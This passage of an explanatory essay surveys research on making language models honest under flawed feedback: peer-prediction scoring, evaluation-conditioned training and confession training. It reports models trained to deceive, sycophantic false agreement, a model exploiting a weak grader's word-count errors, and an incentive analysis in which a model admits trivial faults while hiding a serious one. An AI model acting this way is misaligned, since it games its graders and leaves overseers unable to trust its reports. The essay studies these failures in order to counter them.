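In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle about how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4. The ratio of the radii gives the obvious answer, 3, but going around the larger circle adds a turn. The problem appeared in the SAT, an American university admissions test, in 1982, and the person who set it got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but someone who says 3 is unlikely to predict that others will say 4. Comparing how well people predict one another's answers can therefore show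 who knows more, even without an answer key.

The method for language models has three roles. A source and a target each answer the question, and an expert, which can be a much weaker model, estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after reading the source's. The source's score is

log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 25% to 50%, the source scores log 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, the source scores −0.92. Every participant serves as source with every other participant as target. The expert earns a separate logarithmic score for accurate estimates.

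Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem about this scheme. If all participants and experts start from the same probabilities for everyone's answers, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score.

To test the method, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had copies of the model answer questions from a set of about 37,000, scored the answers by peer prediction, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each question over the lowest-scoring one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any reference answers. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about one sixtieth as many parameters as the Llama model. Training on judgments from an ordinary judge model worked less well, even when the judge had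 7 billion parameters.

They also compared the two methods as lie detectors, using copies of the same model instructed to answer either honestly or deceptively. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert. These tests show that peer prediction can distinguish a model's sincere answers from deliberate falsehoods, but not whether it rewards a true answer that contradicts what most participants sincerely believe.

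A simple calculation suggests it may not. Suppose the expert expects 10% of participants to answer "none" to the Moon question. If it reads one answer of "none", it raises its estimate for the next participant to 30%, and if it reads "the Great Wall", it lowers the estimate to just under 8%. These numbers are consistent with a single set of starting probabilities. The table gives the average score for each answer, depending on how many of the other participants actually say "none".

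| Share of the others who say "none" | Score for "none" | Score for "the Great Wall" |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| 17% | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 5% | −0.18 | 0.01 |

A source that knows the truth scores better by saying "none" only if it expects more than about 17% of the others to say so too. The theorem excludes the bottom row because it assumes that a participant's only private information is its own answer. Under that assumption, a source whose answer is "none" must expect 30% of the others to agree, as the expert does. A language model that recognizes a popular misconception has private information beyond its own answer, and can use it to choose the answer that scores better.

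The case that matters most for ELK is even less favourable because only one participant knows the fact. According to the slides, someone whose information doesn't help predict anyone else's answer has no incentive to report it. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group so large and varied that no participant can be sure of being the only one who knows, but they call this a heuristic and are not satisfied with it.

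A second theorem relaxes the assumption of shared starting probabilities. It covers participants and experts drawn from one varied population, and shows that honesty is nearly an equilibrium if the group is large enough. The required size depends on limits on how much one answer can change the probability of another and how much the members' starting probabilities can differ. With four possible answers and limits that add up to 2 on a logarithmic scale, the theorem requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts to give 95% certainty that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Smaller groups may still work well, as the four participants and one expert in the training experiment did, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

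Neither theorem covers participants who coordinate their lies. Liu and Chen point out that ordinary peer prediction makes honesty the best choice only when the others are honest, and that people in experiments settled on dishonest equilibria more often than on the honest one. Language models might give the same false answers without coordinating, because training on similar text can give them the same misconceptions. Peer prediction replaces the reward for predicting the grader with one for predicting the other participants.

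### Telling the model who is grading

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* assumes that feedback will remain flawed. In this method, developers add a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. When they use the model, they describe an ideal evaluator instead and hope that the model will give the answer such an evaluator would reward.

The researchers tested this on one-digit addition. Each prompt contained a sum and a user's answer, and Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on a number s, which set how strongly the simulated evaluator favored agreement.

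| User's answer | Model says | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 1 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | s |
| Right | "Correct" | 1, or s if s is larger |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0 |

In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt showed how suggestible the evaluator was. When the user's answer is wrong, honesty earns more reward if s is below 1, and flattery earns more if s is above 1. The researchers then tested the model with a label of 0%, which indicated a stricter evaluator than any it had seen in training.

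The rate of false agreement averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained on the same rewards without labels. Randomly assigned labels didn't help (47.6%), so the model had to learn what the labels meant. Of the nine runs behind the 21.6% average, six learned to follow the label, while the other three kept agreeing with users almost regardless of the sum.

The comparison also needs care because the model already agreed falsely 47.4% of the time before any training. If s was spread evenly over its range, a model without labels would earn an average of 1 for either reply to a wrong answer, so the reward wouldn't push it to change. The experiment therefore shows that labels can help a model use the honest half of its feedback, but not that they can overcome feedback that always favours the same mistake.

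A second experiment is closer to that case. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on political articles, all slanted to the left or the right, with labels that described the slant, then asked it for unbiased writing. An automatic judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before training, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop. The researchers present both experiments as small demonstrations, and they warn that the judge may have favoured this writing because a closely related model had written the training articles.

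Nobody seems to have tried the method on stated confidence, but it would be easy to adapt. Developers might tell the model in one prompt that a hurried layman will mark the answer, in another that a specialist will, and in the final one that the evaluator knows all the facts. The model would still have a reason to simulate the grader in training, and the developers would rely on it to simulate a better-informed one when given the final prompt. This could work well for the Great Wall answer, because a model that knows what both laymen and specialists think can learn how the labels relate to the truth.

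The labels don't show the model how to treat a flaw that no specialist would find. The model could read "an evaluator who knows all the facts" literally or as an especially careful specialist, and both readings fit every training prompt. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers this situation, in which good performance in training can't show which policy the model has learned. In the arithmetic experiment, the model could do the sums, and training had already rewarded it for correcting users whenever s was below 1, so a label of 0% required little further generalization.

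### Confessions with their own judge

In confession training, which OpenAI introduced in December 2025, the model has to list the explicit and implicit instructions for its answer, assess whether it followed each one, and mention any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate judge scores this confession for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

In one experiment, the model had to write lines with a set number of words, and a weak grader marked its answers. The grader initially caught about half of the answers with a wrong word count, but this share fell as the reward for the answer taught the model to exploit the grader's mistakes. Meanwhile, the share of these wrong answers that the model confessed to rose to 100%.

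It is not clear how much of this improvement came from the confession reward, because the researchers had not run the same experiment without it. They expected that confessions in that experiment would have stayed about as accurate as they were at the start, but one critic thought they might have improved anyway as the model learned the trick. The model may also have become more thorough in checking its work rather than more honest about what it already knew. This was a favourable case for the method, since a word count is easy to verify once somebody has pointed it out.

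Faults that the judge probably won't notice are harder to deal with. A commenter on the work gave an example in which the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the fault, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as inaccurate. If the penalty is 1 in both cases, keeping quiet loses 0.001 on average and confessing loses 0.05, so the model does better to mention a few trivial faults and leave out the serious one. To reverse this, the penalty for a hidden fault would have to be more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood confession. The commenter suggested a large bonus for the most serious accurate admission, which might work for faults that the judge has a reasonable chance of understanding.

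The researchers replied that they were exploring ways to strengthen the judge, for example by giving it more computing time than the model it judges. They were also adding a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. They argued that a model that can't predict exactly what it will get away with is safer confessing, since it can supply the evidence and the judge will probably believe it. A confession can also flag a difficult question without resolving it, which gives the judge less to get wrong. They think that with enough training, honest confession could become a reflex.

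In confidence training, the method would let a model state 95% confidence in the Great Wall answer and then confess that it believes the answer is false. The model would still have an incentive to state 95%, but the confession would warn the user, unless the confession's judge shared the grader's misconception and marked it as a mistake.

Developers can avoid this by building tasks with known faults, so that the judge can recognize a true confession however well the fault is hidden. This again relies on a labeller with inside knowledge, and it has the same limit. The model might learn to confess everything its developers would want to know, or only the kinds of fault that somebody could have planted.
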